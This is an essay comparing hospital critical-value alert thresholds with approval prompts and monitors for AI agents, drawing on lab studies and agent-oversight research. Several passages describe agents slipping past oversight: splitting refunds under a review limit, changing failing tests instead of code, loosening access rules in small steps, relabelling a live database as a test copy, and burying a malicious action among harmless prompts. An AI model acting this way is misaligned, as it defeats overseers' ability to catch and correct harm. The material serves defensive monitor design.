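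Emory's revision, completed in June 2007, covered more tests. According to CAP TODAY, Emory's two core laboratories had been making 1,500 calls a week. Eight tests accounted for 93% of the calls, so the team concentrated on those eight.

| Test | Old limit | New limit | Calls per week before | Calls per week after | Calls removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haematocrit, low | 25% | 20% | not reported | not reported | over 320 |
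| Haemoglobin, low | 8.1 g/dL | 6.6 g/dL | 202 | 33 | 169 |
| Troponin, high | 0.05 ng/mL | 0.5 ng/mL | 167 | 43 | 124 |
| Platelets, low | 50,000 per µL | 25,000 per µL | 134 | 42 | 92 |
| White blood cells, low | 2,500 per µL | 2,000 per µL | 117 | 65 | 52 |
| Calcium, low | 7 mg/dL | 6.6 mg/dL | 64 | 22 | 42 |
| Glucose, low and high | 50 and 400 mg/dL | 45 and 450 mg/dL | 78 | 51 | 27 |
| Potassium, low | 3 mmol/L | unchanged | not reported | not reported | 0 |
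| Total | | | | | over 826 |

The total, 826 calls a week, is about 55% of the original 1,500. At six minutes each, those calls take 83 hours, which fits Emory's estimate that the project saved the work of almost two full-time staff.

Well over half of the reduction came from haemoglobin and haematocrit, which measure nearly the same thing. Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, and haematocrit is the share of blood volume those cells take up, so the two normally fall together. If technologists sometimes reported both in one conversation, the number of conversations fell by less than the table suggests. Agent deployers should look for similar pairs, such as alerts for the number of records deleted and for a sudden drop in the size of the same table.

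Emory raised its critical limit for troponin, which rises when heart muscle is damaged, partly because documenting critical results was delaying their release to the emergency department.

The clinicians on Emory's medical practice committee rejected one of the laboratory's proposals, to call about low potassium only below 2.7 mmol/L instead of 3. The lower limit was in line with the six academic centres the laboratory had consulted, but Emory had many outpatients, and the committee feared missing people with a potassium of 2.7 or 2.8. An inpatient with that result will probably have another blood test soon, whereas an outpatient may be at home with nobody checking. A separate limit for inpatients could have met the committee's concern and still saved some calls.

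Emory counted calls and staff time, and reported that clinicians were pleased to have less to document. None of this proves that patients were equally safe. There were 169 fewer calls a week about low haemoglobin. If one in 500 of those calls would have prevented serious harm, the change would harm about 18 patients a year, spread across three hospitals and a clinic. Staff would probably not notice a pattern in those cases unless they looked for one. To check, the laboratory could compare how quickly patients with results between the old and new limits got a transfusion before and after the change.

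Emory was also testing a second check at discharge. If a doctor tried to discharge a patient with a haemoglobin below 7 or platelets below 20,000, for example, the computer would prompt the doctor to confirm. This kind of check makes it less risky to loosen the main list, because it catches some missed results while staff can still treat the patient easily. For a coding agent, the equivalent point is when its work is released to customers. A reviewer could then look at all the minor warnings the agent had logged instead of interrupting someone.

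### Replaying an agent's log

An agent deployer can test a new threshold in the same way, by running logged actions through the new rule and counting how many it would have escalated. Suppose a company's customer-service agents need approval for every refund above £50, which produces 400 prompts a week. In the log, 250 of those prompts were for refunds between £50 and £100, and reviewers correctly refused five of these, worth £350 in total. If each prompt costs £2 in reviewer time, the company is spending £500 a week to save £350, and it should raise the limit to £100.

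The calculation counts only the errors that reviewers caught. If reviewers also approved a lot of bad refunds, a clearer prompt might work better than a higher limit.

The company also needs to log the actions the agent took without a prompt. Laboratories keep every result, so they can model a stricter limit as easily as a looser one. A company that records only its prompts can model the effect of raising the limit to £100, but not of lowering it to £25.

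Replaying a log is a reliable test of a new limit only if the limit won't change what people and agents do. That is a reasonable assumption for potassium levels, which don't respond to the laboratory's limit. But customers who learn that nobody reviews refunds below £100 may start asking for £99, and an agent whose £120 refund was refused may split it into two of £60. After changing the limit, the company should plot the refunds again and look for a cluster just below it. It should also apply the limit to the total paid to each customer, so that splitting a refund doesn't avoid review.

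### Silence on repeat results

A laboratory can also cut calls without moving any threshold, by not phoning again about a problem it has already reported. Emory's systems flagged about 3,000 critical values a week, twice as many as its staff phoned. Once staff had called about a critical result, they didn't call about later ones for the same test unless a normal result had come in between. The exceptions were potassium and glucose, which they called about every time. If this rule explains the difference, it saved about 1,500 calls a week, nearly twice as many as the new thresholds later saved.

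Repeats were just as common at a large hospital in Hangzhou, China. Yang, Zhou and Yang (2013), in *Analysis of Laboratory Repeat Critical Values at a Large Tertiary Teaching Hospital*, counted 30,400 critical values for 11 tests in 2010. Of these, 14,444 were first results, counting each patient once per test, so just over half were repeats. The share of patients with a repeat ranged from 12.5% for glucose to 57.7% for white blood cells.

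The effect of a rule limiting repeat calls depends heavily on the test. *Recurring Critical Results and Their Impact on the Volume of Critical Calls* (2021) analyzed five months of results from a hospital that did not call about a critical result if the previous result was also critical and less than 24 hours old. Without that rule, daily calls would have risen by 11% for the least affected test and by 155% for the most affected. Most of the 15 North American laboratories surveyed in the same study restricted repeat calls in some way.

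Nathan Spell, Emory's chief quality officer, objected that the same number can mean different things in different patients. A young patient with leukaemia may tolerate a very low haemoglobin because it has been low for weeks. In a patient who had surgery yesterday, the same value may be a sign of internal bleeding, and a further fall would mean the treatment given after the first call isn't working. Spell thought it was probably safer to call about every critical value, but he was willing to be proved wrong and asked the laboratory to study how the rule affected patients.

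The Hangzhou figures seem to support him. Among patients with a single critical potassium result, 4.5% died, compared with about 10% of those who had two or three. For patients with four or more, the paper gives 20.2% in one place and 10.2% in another. Yang and colleagues conclude that laboratories need strong reasons before they stop calling about repeats. But sicker patients have more abnormal results, and their doctors may already be watching them closely. Repeats do identify patients in danger, but the hospital phoned about every one, so there was no group without repeat calls to test whether a second call helps.

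Their argument about timing is more persuasive. The median gap between critical results was four hours for blood pH, 17 for potassium and 49 for platelets. After eight hours a new shift has usually started, and the new staff may not know about the first call. The researchers would therefore allow silence only within eight hours. On this reasoning, silence should last only while somebody who knows about the problem is still responsible for the patient.

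Other hospitals wait much longer before calling again about a similar result. For blood counts, Croal and Godber advise that laboratories need not make urgent contact if the haematology department knows the patient and has seen a similar result within seven days. In September 2026 the University of Chicago's laboratories lengthened the interval between repeat calls about persistently low blood counts from seven or 14 days to 30 days (Gurbuxani, Newton and Brewer, 2026, *Hematology Critical Value Changes*). They still call every time about a haematocrit below 15% or platelets below 5,000.

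Pausing alerts for 30 days makes sense for a patient whose cancer treatment is expected to keep their platelets low. But the Chicago rule applies wherever the patient is, including the emergency department. A patient with persistently low platelets who comes in after a car crash has a new reason to bleed, and the doctor treating them may not know about the earlier result unless someone looks for it in the record.

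Agents produce a lot of repeat alerts. One agent may retry a failing command 40 times, and 50 agents may all report the same expired security certificate. The system should send one alert for each problem, with a running count, and another if the problem spreads or gets worse, or when a new person comes on duty.

Grouping is much safer for findings than for approvals. Forty reports of an expired certificate can be grouped because they describe one problem, but each payment in a group of 40 moves more money, and a person who approves the first hasn't necessarily approved the rest. One approval can cover a group of actions only if the prompt states the group's limits, such as "up to ten refunds of no more than £30 each, for order 4471".

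Spell's objection applies here too. Deleting 200 files may be routine in a temporary test folder and disastrous on the server that customers use, even if the two commands are almost identical. A rule that groups alerts by the text of the command would treat the second as a repeat of the first. The rule should also compare what the commands affect.

### Alerts on change

A laboratory can avoid repeated alerts about an unchanged result by alerting staff when the result changes. Croal and Godber recommend that software select results by their absolute value or by how much they have changed since the last test. For patients being monitored for an abnormal blood protein linked to myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, they advise referral when the protein rises by more than 25% and by more than 5 grams per litre. Requiring both excludes trivial changes in very small amounts and proportionally small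 fluctuations in large ones. An alert on an AI agent's spending could likewise require that the daily cost has doubled and risen by at least £50.

*Effect of a Laboratory Result Pager on Provider Behavior* (2011) describes a detailed system of this kind that Samal, Stavroudis and colleagues built for a 45-bed newborn intensive care unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Every ten minutes, software checked for new results from 27 tests and paged the doctor on duty about abnormal ones. Each test had a level that triggered a page, a rule for suppressing that page, and a more extreme level that always triggered one. For low sodium, the software paged at 129 or below, unless a result from the previous 24 hours was no more than 3% higher than the new one. At 125 or below, it always paged.

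This rule handles stable patients well but can miss a slow decline. Suppose a baby's sodium falls from 131 to 128 and then to 126, with less than 24 hours between tests. The first result is too high to trigger a page. Each later one is within 3% of the one before, so the software suppresses both pages. Nobody is paged until the sodium reaches 125. A better rule would compare each result with the last one that somebody was told about, or with a normal value if nobody has been told yet.

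The suppression rules removed 199 alerts, or 23%, over about two months. The researchers compared how often doctors responded to abnormal results with an appropriate order before and after the pager was introduced, and found no significant difference (odds ratio 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.30). The doctors already reviewed new results together at about three in the morning and again before the morning round, so the pager often alerted them to results they were about to see anyway. One doctor described opening and shutting the pager just to stop the beeping.

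The study was short, and the doctors may have expected little from the pager because an earlier prototype had given too many false alarms. Still, cutting the number of alerts by a quarter did not make the rest useful. Before building an alert, a deployer should find out whether its recipients would learn the same thing within the hour from a dashboard or a daily review.

Slow decline is a particular risk with agents because they can do a lot of damage in small steps. An agent that loosens a server's access rules a little in each of 30 changes may never trigger an alert based only on the latest change. The monitor should compare the current rules with the last version a person approved.

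### Different limits for different wards

At a 2008 conference covered by CAP TODAY, Dennis Dietzen, who ran the core laboratory at St. Louis Children's Hospital, described a call from an infectious disease specialist who wanted to know why nobody had called about a patient's ALT, a liver enzyme. It had risen from 125 to 350, but the laboratory's limit for calling was 600. When Dietzen asked what the doctor would have done, the doctor said "probably nothing immediately", but would have liked to know. Dietzen imagined that if the laboratory had lowered the limit to 300, a liver specialist would have complained about getting 25 calls in one morning.

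One way to tune an alert list is to give each ward its own limits. The Hangzhou laboratory called most wards about platelet counts below 20 billion per litre, but called the haematology ward, where low counts are common, only about counts below 10 billion. It had no separate haematology limit for white blood cell counts, which produced more critical values and more repeats than any other test. Yang and colleagues warn that ward-specific limits are hard to set for intensive care and emergency departments because their patients have a wide range of illnesses.

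A hospital in Sichuan changed its critical-value limits ward by ward in 2020, after its laboratory staff met the clinical departments. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FOCUS-PDCA can effectively optimize the critical value of test items*, compared the share of samples with critical values before and after the change. The share fell from between 16% and 21%, depending on the month, to between 2% and 4% in haematology, and from about 12% to about 5% in the main intensive care unit.

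In the infectious disease department, the share rose from under 2% to between 3% and 6% because it had asked for tighter limits on clotting tests. This is good evidence that departments chose limits to suit their patients and weren't just asking for fewer calls. However, the researchers didn't measure patient outcomes. The pandemic probably also changed who was in hospital during 2020, although a fall as large as the one in haematology is hard to explain that way.

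The agent equivalent of a ward is the environment the agent works in. A software company could let agents delete files freely in a test environment, require them to ask before deleting anything customers use, and forbid them to delete backups. Whoever sets these limits needs to make sure that the agent can't decide how its environment is classified, because an agent that can label a live database as a test copy can give itself the looser limit.

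The right alert threshold depends on the number of cases as well as the setting. Dietzen's laboratory treated any detectable level of aspirin or paracetamol in a child as critical, because it couldn't know when the child had swallowed the drug. This was practical because the laboratory saw so few cases; he said that an adult laboratory with the same rule would be on the phone forever. Deployers can likewise escalate every instance of a rare but worrying event to a person, such as an agent using a password that nobody gave it, if it happens only twice a month.

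### Tiers with different deadlines

With a single threshold, a laboratory must treat each result as either an emergency or routine. In the early 2000s a coalition of Massachusetts hospitals, regulators and professional bodies proposed three colour-coded tiers. Red results, such as a potassium of 6 or more, indicate immediate danger to the patient, and somebody must telephone the responsible clinician within an hour. Orange results need attention within the shift (six to eight hours). Yellow results, such as a biopsy that shows cancer, must reach the clinician within three days. Email is enough for orange and yellow results, but the recipient must acknowledge results in all three tiers.

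D. Robert Dufour, a consultant at the VA Medical Center in Washington, told MLO in 2009 that his hospital had adopted a similar scheme and made significantly fewer calls as a result. The Massachusetts scheme also stopped repeat calls for many tests, so it is impossible to tell how much of the reduction came from the tiers.

In 2008, the Mayo Clinic was planning its own second tier of alerts. Its laboratory phoned about a patient's INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, at a limit of 6. For inpatients with an INR above 5, it planned to message the doctor's inbox. Without this second tier, the laboratory would have to either phone about an INR of 5.5 or leave the doctor to find it. Paula Santrach, who chaired the committee responsible, said the criterion was whether a result was important enough to interrupt a doctor's work and divert attention to that patient.

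The right deadline can also depend on where the patient is. Under the UK guidance, a hospital doctor should hear about a very low magnesium result within two hours, but 24 hours is soon enough for a family doctor's patient whose result arrives out of hours.

Tiers can also separate the worst results from those just past the threshold. Valerie Neff Newitt describes a review at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, that found a few cases where staff received the call in time but treatment came too late. Some of these patients had results far beyond the threshold. A potassium of 8.5 and one of 6.6 may both be critical, but a laboratory that handles them the same way gives the recipient no sign that the first is much more urgent.

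For agents, a deployer could use three tiers like these:

- **Red:** page the person on duty at once, for example when an agent has sent customer records to an outside address.
- **Orange:** put the matter in a queue that somebody must clear before the end of the shift, for example when an agent has failed the same test several times and changed the test instead of the code.
- **Yellow:** include it in a weekly review, for example when an agent has found an outdated software library.

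The deadline should depend on how quickly the harm grows while nobody acts. For an action held for approval, only the harm caused by the delay counts. A request to delete a database can therefore wait until morning, even though the deletion would be catastrophic, but a small data leak that is already under way can't wait that long.

Alert tiers work only if the top tier, red, stays small. Each team has a reason to label its own alerts red, because people answer red alerts first. A deployer can limit this by capping the number of alerts in each tier, such as five red alerts a week. If a team wants to add a new kind of alert to a tier, the deployer can also require it to show which existing kind should move down.

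### Tightening a list, and who decides

Most of the changes described so far reduced calls, and hospitals still make changes for that reason. Southern Health (2025), a health authority in Manitoba, revised its limits for blood counts partly to ease "fatigue at both ends" of the telephone. Island Health (2024), on Vancouver Island, consulted clinicians before making a similar revision.

Hospitals also make their alert lists stricter. On 17 December 2024, Virginia Commonwealth University's hospital lowered the potassium level above which laboratory staff must call from 6.1 to 5.9 mmol/L. According to VCU Medical Center's *Potassium* (2024), it did so because its electronic order form for high potassium already called for urgent treatment above 5.9. Before the change, a patient with a potassium of 6.0 or 6.1 qualified for urgent treatment, but the laboratory had no duty to call anyone. Specialists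 from emergency medicine, kidney medicine, intensive care and internal medicine had recently revised the treatment guidelines together.

HCA Healthcare's North Carolina division raised its lower alert limit for haemoglobin from 6.0 to 7.0 g/dL in February 2026 (HCA Center for Clinical Advancement, *Clinical Updates*, 2026). Emory lowered its limit from 8.1 to 6.6 in 2007. Both changes brought the limit close to 7, the level at which doctors commonly consider a transfusion. Lifespan, a hospital group in Rhode Island, also uses 7.0 in its *Critical Values List*, and calls again only if the haemoglobin falls below 5.0.

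An agent's alert list can come to conflict with other rules, as the potassium limit did. If a company's finance policy requires a manager to sign off payments above £1,000, but its agents ask for approval only above £2,000, payments between those amounts will break the policy without anybody noticing. Replaying the log can't reveal this gap, because it shows only how many prompts each threshold would produce. Somebody has to compare the alert list with the company's policies whenever either changes.

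In hospitals, that responsibility usually belongs to a named body. UCHealth's *System-Wide Laboratory Critical Value Standardization* (2026) announced a single list for the entire Colorado hospital group, approved by its Medical Executive Committee. Some sites gained critical values and others lost them, depending on their old lists. At Emory, the laboratory proposed changes and clinicians decided whether to adopt them, so neither the people who made the calls nor those who received them could change the list alone.

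An agent deployment needs a named owner for its alert list too, preferably someone responsible for both losses and the time people spend on prompts. Someone responsible only for security will tend to add alerts, and someone responsible only for speed will tend to remove them. For each change, the owner should record the reason, the expected number of prompts, and a date for checking that estimate.

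When nobody owns the alert list, individual users tune it themselves. At Dufour's hospital, the electronic record could alert doctors to every critical result, but many had switched the alerts off. Other alerts went to a senior doctor who hadn't ordered the test or was on holiday. The hospital therefore kept reporting critical results by telephone.

Users of agents do much the same when they tick "always allow" to stop a prompt from coming back. They usually want to get on with the task and have seen only a few examples of the action, nearly all harmless. They don't see how often it has caused trouble for other people. The permission may also outlast the task. A developer who allows an agent to run any database command while working on a test copy may forget about that permission by the time the agent has access to the real database.

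Such permissions should expire when the task ends or the environment changes, and prompts for some actions should not offer the option. The owner should be able to see which prompts users silence. If 60 of 80 developers have silenced the same prompt, the owner can replay those actions from the log and check whether the prompt was ever useful. If it wasn't, the owner can remove it for everyone. Otherwise, the owner should rewrite it so that dangerous cases look different from harmless ones.

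## When more alerts mean fewer problems caught

An alert that nobody has silenced can still fail if the person who receives it has too many others to read. In 2010 Hardeep Singh and colleagues surveyed primary care practitioners in the US Veterans Affairs (VA) health system, whose electronic records deliver test results and other notices to an inbox. Of 5,001 people invited, 2,590 replied. Respondents reported receiving a median of 63 alerts a day, according to I.M. Matters' *‘Information overload’ may cause missed EHR alerts* (2013). About 87% called the number excessive, 70% said they received more than they could manage effectively, and 30% said that in the past year they had missed an abnormal result and that this had delayed a patient's care.

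These answers are good evidence of how practitioners felt about their inboxes but weaker evidence of how many results were missed, because people can't report a miss they never discovered. In *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge*, a small survey of hospital paediatricians, 11 of 25 said they had missed a result in the past year and another 11 weren't sure. Nearly half of the VA practitioners didn't reply to their survey, and their inboxes may have been better or worse than those of the practitioners who did.

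VA practitioners who felt they had more alerts than they could manage were more likely to report a missed result that delayed care (odds ratio 2.20, 95% confidence interval 1.37 to 3.52). But the number of alerts they reported receiving was unrelated to missed results. Perhaps whether 63 alerts are manageable depends on how much free time a doctor has. Or doctors who have missed a result may conclude afterwards that they had too many alerts. Practitioners who found the software easy to use reported fewer misses, and Singh's team warned that cutting alerts alone might not be enough.

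*Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* (Hysong, Sawhney and colleagues, 2011) describes focus groups at two VA sites. One doctor reported receiving 60 to 70 alerts a day and spending two to three minutes on each, a total of two to three and a half hours, with no time set aside for it. Many alerts had nothing to do with test results. One participant from the same site thought the workload would halve if other departments dealt with their own alerts instead of treating primary care as a backup.

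VA incident investigations include cases with even more notifications. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* describes one clinician who missed test results while receiving more than 100 notifications a day, and another who missed an abnormal result while covering for a colleague on a day with more than 200. Investigators look only at cases that went wrong, so these reports can't show how often clinicians who get 200 notifications in a day miss nothing.

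### What the logs show

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of computer logs, rather than recollections, from 112 clinicians at health centres in and around New York. The software reminded them about recommended care, such as a vaccine that was due, and the typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Acceptance did not vary with the clinician's number of patients or visits.

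A 30% fall is steep enough that adding reminders can reduce the total number accepted. If it applied at every level, increasing reminders from one to three per visit would raise the number accepted by about half, but increasing them from three to six would cut it by almost a third. The typical clinician in the study already received 3.2 per visit.

This calculation assumes that differences between clinicians show what would happen if one clinician received more reminders. Clinicians who received more reminders may have rejected more because more were needless, and a rejected reminder isn't always a missed problem. The wider evidence is also mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. A more recent review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, covers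 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty found mainly negative effects, and some described staff who ignored alarms or switched them off.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published the closest experiment on AI agents. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

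Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. The automated check used in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check performed equally well throughout.

Alert fatigue would predict this decline, but the decline accounts for only a small part of the failure. If every tester had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would still have approved about five in six dangerous commands. Habits from earlier work, prompts that were hard to judge and having nothing at stake could all have contributed. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

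Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command wiped the test machine. A developer protecting a real customer database might do much better. The study shows how badly people can review prompts when they have little at stake, but 13.6% is probably too low an estimate for careful users.

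In Anthropic's usage data, people doing their own work approve 97% of permission prompts, which may be sensible if almost all the commands are safe. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to push back, although some may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they have spotted a danger.

Many users have also stopped some of the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which are almost as permissive because a Python script can do nearly anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

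Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using another model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Nobody assigned users to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they were doing. The flagging system may also have picked up more harmless sessions in one mode, which would lower that mode's percentage without making it safer.

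### Why fewer prompts may not be enough

If volume were the only problem, people should do better with a shorter list. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. A second group saw only ten, including all seven overreaching ones, because a model had already classified the other eight as acceptable and allowed them.

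The shorter list raised the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to need action, from 39% to 70%. Yet participants blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions with the full list and 53.9% with the shorter one. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit at higher volumes. Some of the overreach was also harmless enough that people may have welcomed it. More than 80% of each group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight.

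A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Each participant saw about 11 prompts, and the group blocked only about 40% of the overreach.

The content of the prompt seems to matter more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks fine, but several steps earlier the agent had filled the file with raw invoice data that the user had said not to share. Participants who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. Those who saw a prompt that quoted the user's restriction, listed the relevant steps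 and stated their combined effect approved 24%. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (86% compared with 92%).

Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing information. A plain list of events in time order already cut unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the further drop to 24% could be due to chance. The fuller prompt took a median of 33 seconds to judge instead of 16. At that rate, 200 prompts would take nearly two hours instead of just under one, so good prompts are practical only if there aren't many of them.

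Uninformative prompts appear in real complaints too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports about agents and files partly to user review. In 80, users had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows everything the script does.

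### A reviewer who gets tired

The number of problems a reviewer catches is the number of dangerous actions they see multiplied by the share they recognise. Adding alerts increases the number they see but may reduce the share they recognise. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous, and its owner can set the alert threshold at one of three levels.

| Alerts shown | Dangerous actions among them | Positive predictive value | Share the reviewer catches | Caught | Never shown | Shown but approved |
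|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 90% | 5.4 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 9 | 18% | 70% | 6.3 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 10 | 5% | 20% | 2.0 | 0 | 8.0 |

Going from ten alerts to 50 is worthwhile because the reviewer sees three more dangerous actions and loses less than a quarter of their accuracy. Going from 50 to 200 adds only one more dangerous action, and the reviewer would need to catch at least 63% of what they see to break even. In the C/B rule, C has to include the problems that an extra alert causes the reviewer to miss elsewhere.

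Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a more detailed model in which a reviewer catches every dangerous action until they have seen a set number of alerts, called their capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each alert, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 50th alert and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

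Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which a person should have checked or stopped. Rules and a language model scored each action for risk, and every action above a chosen score went to the simulated reviewer. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the safest policy escalated 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while escalating everything let through 57%. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy escalated 72% and let through 22%, while escalating everything let through 39%.

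In the model, an attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. If the system escalates 88% of the harmless actions, the reviewer has already seen 44 alerts and approves the malicious action about 40% of the time. If it escalates 26%, the reviewer has seen only 13 and is still fresh.

Turan acknowledges that the peak below full escalation follows from the assumption about fatigue, and that nobody has fitted the curve to real reviewers. Deployers shouldn't copy the figures of 64% and 72%, because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous. Very few are in ordinary use, so the best rate there would probably be much lower.

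The simulated reviewer also starts out catching everything, while Anthropic's testers caught 17% at the beginning. If the testers' rates applied to the example in the table, the reviewer would catch about one dangerous action with ten alerts and about half of one with 200. Fewer alerts would still be better, but neither setting would offer much protection.

### Automated checks as a first filter

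One response is to let software make most of the decisions and call a person only when it can't. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan. When the automated check blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

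The check has two stages. The first quickly flags anything suspicious, and the second reasons about the flagged actions and releases most of them. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also released some dangerous actions, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% in a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

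If a person did the second stage's job instead, they would receive about 850 needless prompts for every 10,000 harmless actions. To match the software, they would have to catch 89% of the overstepping actions that the first stage flagged. Anthropic's testers caught 14%, though with a different set of commands.

The main objection to filtering alerts is that reviewers don't see the problems the filter misses. In the table's first row, four dangerous actions run without anyone seeing them. The software that Hossain and colleagues built to supply their prompts detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test, and a reviewer relying on it would not have seen the other 13. A person who sees everything at least has a chance of catching what the software misses.

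In Anthropic's experiment, that chance was small. The automated check let through 116 dangerous commands, and testers refused only six (5%). They did better on the dangerous commands that the check blocked, refusing 15%. Adding the testers' decisions to the check's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

But "clearly dangerous" commands are the easiest test for a filter. Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested the automated checks in three products on vaguer requests, such as one to delete old files without specifying whose, in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). Claude Code's check approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the intended scope, Qwen Code's approved 80%, and the one in OpenAI's Codex approved 93%. Replacing the checking models with stronger ones from the same companies didn't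 reliably help.

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that wasn't in the user's request or in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the missing rules, the checks approved only 8% to 26% of those actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. In 384 new runs with the rules stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions.

The user who asked for the clean-up knows whose files they meant, but a filter can't reliably determine this. The best time to ask the user is before the work starts, when one question about scope could prevent many later prompts. Real users will write less complete rules than the researchers, who took theirs from the benchmark's answer key. Even so, a rule such as "only my files, and only in the test folder" would stop the most obvious mistakes.

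Random checks of the actions that ran without escalation will find some of the filter's misses, but slowly. If one allowed action in 2,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who checks 200 a week will find one about every ten weeks. Sampling irreversible or far-reaching actions more heavily would find the serious misses sooner. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

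### How agents may weaken their reviewers

Cutting the number of prompts helps only if the reviewer can still judge the ones that remain. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that working with agents erodes that ability. They draw on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied how people supervise automated systems. She pointed out that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, even though they must still take over when something unusual goes wrong. Similarly, a developer who has left all database work to an agent for a year may no longer recognise a dangerous command.

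They also blame the way current agents work, because users have to do their own task and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and a fluent explanation makes approval feel safe. A laboratory that phones in a potassium result doesn't put the doctor in this position, because the doctor hasn't handed the patient's care over to the laboratory. Doctors still treat their patients, so they retain the skills they need to judge the next call.

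Mitchell and colleagues warn that training could make this worse. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. But tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so an agent trained on their approvals would learn to write more summaries like that. Users would then check the agent's work even less carefully, making their next round of approvals a less reliable sign of good work. This could happen without any developer intending it.

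The argument about lost practice has more support than the argument about training, which is a prediction. But much of the evidence for lost practice comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from developers' own accounts. Anthropic's experiment measured a decline within one session, not over months. Ancker and colleagues looked for a gradual decline in responses after clinics introduced six new reminders and didn't find one, so people don't inevitably stop responding to alerts.

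Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan the user has to keep in mind. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary, but point out that an explanation can increase trust even when it is wrong.

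Software already outperforms the typical reviewer, at least in Anthropic's test, so there seems to be little point in preserving reviewers' skills for routine commands. But somebody still has to decide what the user wanted and whether a risky change to a live system is worth making. A filter that works well also makes Bainbridge's problem worse, because the reviewer gets less practice and sees mostly difficult cases.

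Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies meant to keep reviewers in practice without adding hundreds of prompts. Reviewers could regularly do some of the work without an agent, and take turns so that nobody reviews for too long. Employers could plant known errors to check whether reviewers notice them, and avoid assigning reviews to anyone who benefits from a quick approval.

They also suggest having people review a finished block of work instead of each command. That fits Anthropic's finding that users reject far more plans than individual prompts. But reviewing finished work is safe only if someone can still undo it. A plan can be changed before the agent acts, though Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan. Irreversible steps therefore still need their own check just before the agent takes them.

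## Getting the alert to one person who can act

Even a rested reviewer with a clear prompt can't prevent harm if the alert goes to someone else. In early 2008, researchers reviewed two months of records from two Toronto hospitals and found that 14% of pages went to a doctor who was off duty and out of the building, according to HealthDay's *Pages to Doctors Don't Always Hit the Mark*. Staff didn't reach one doctor who was available all day because someone had miscopied the paper schedule onto a whiteboard.

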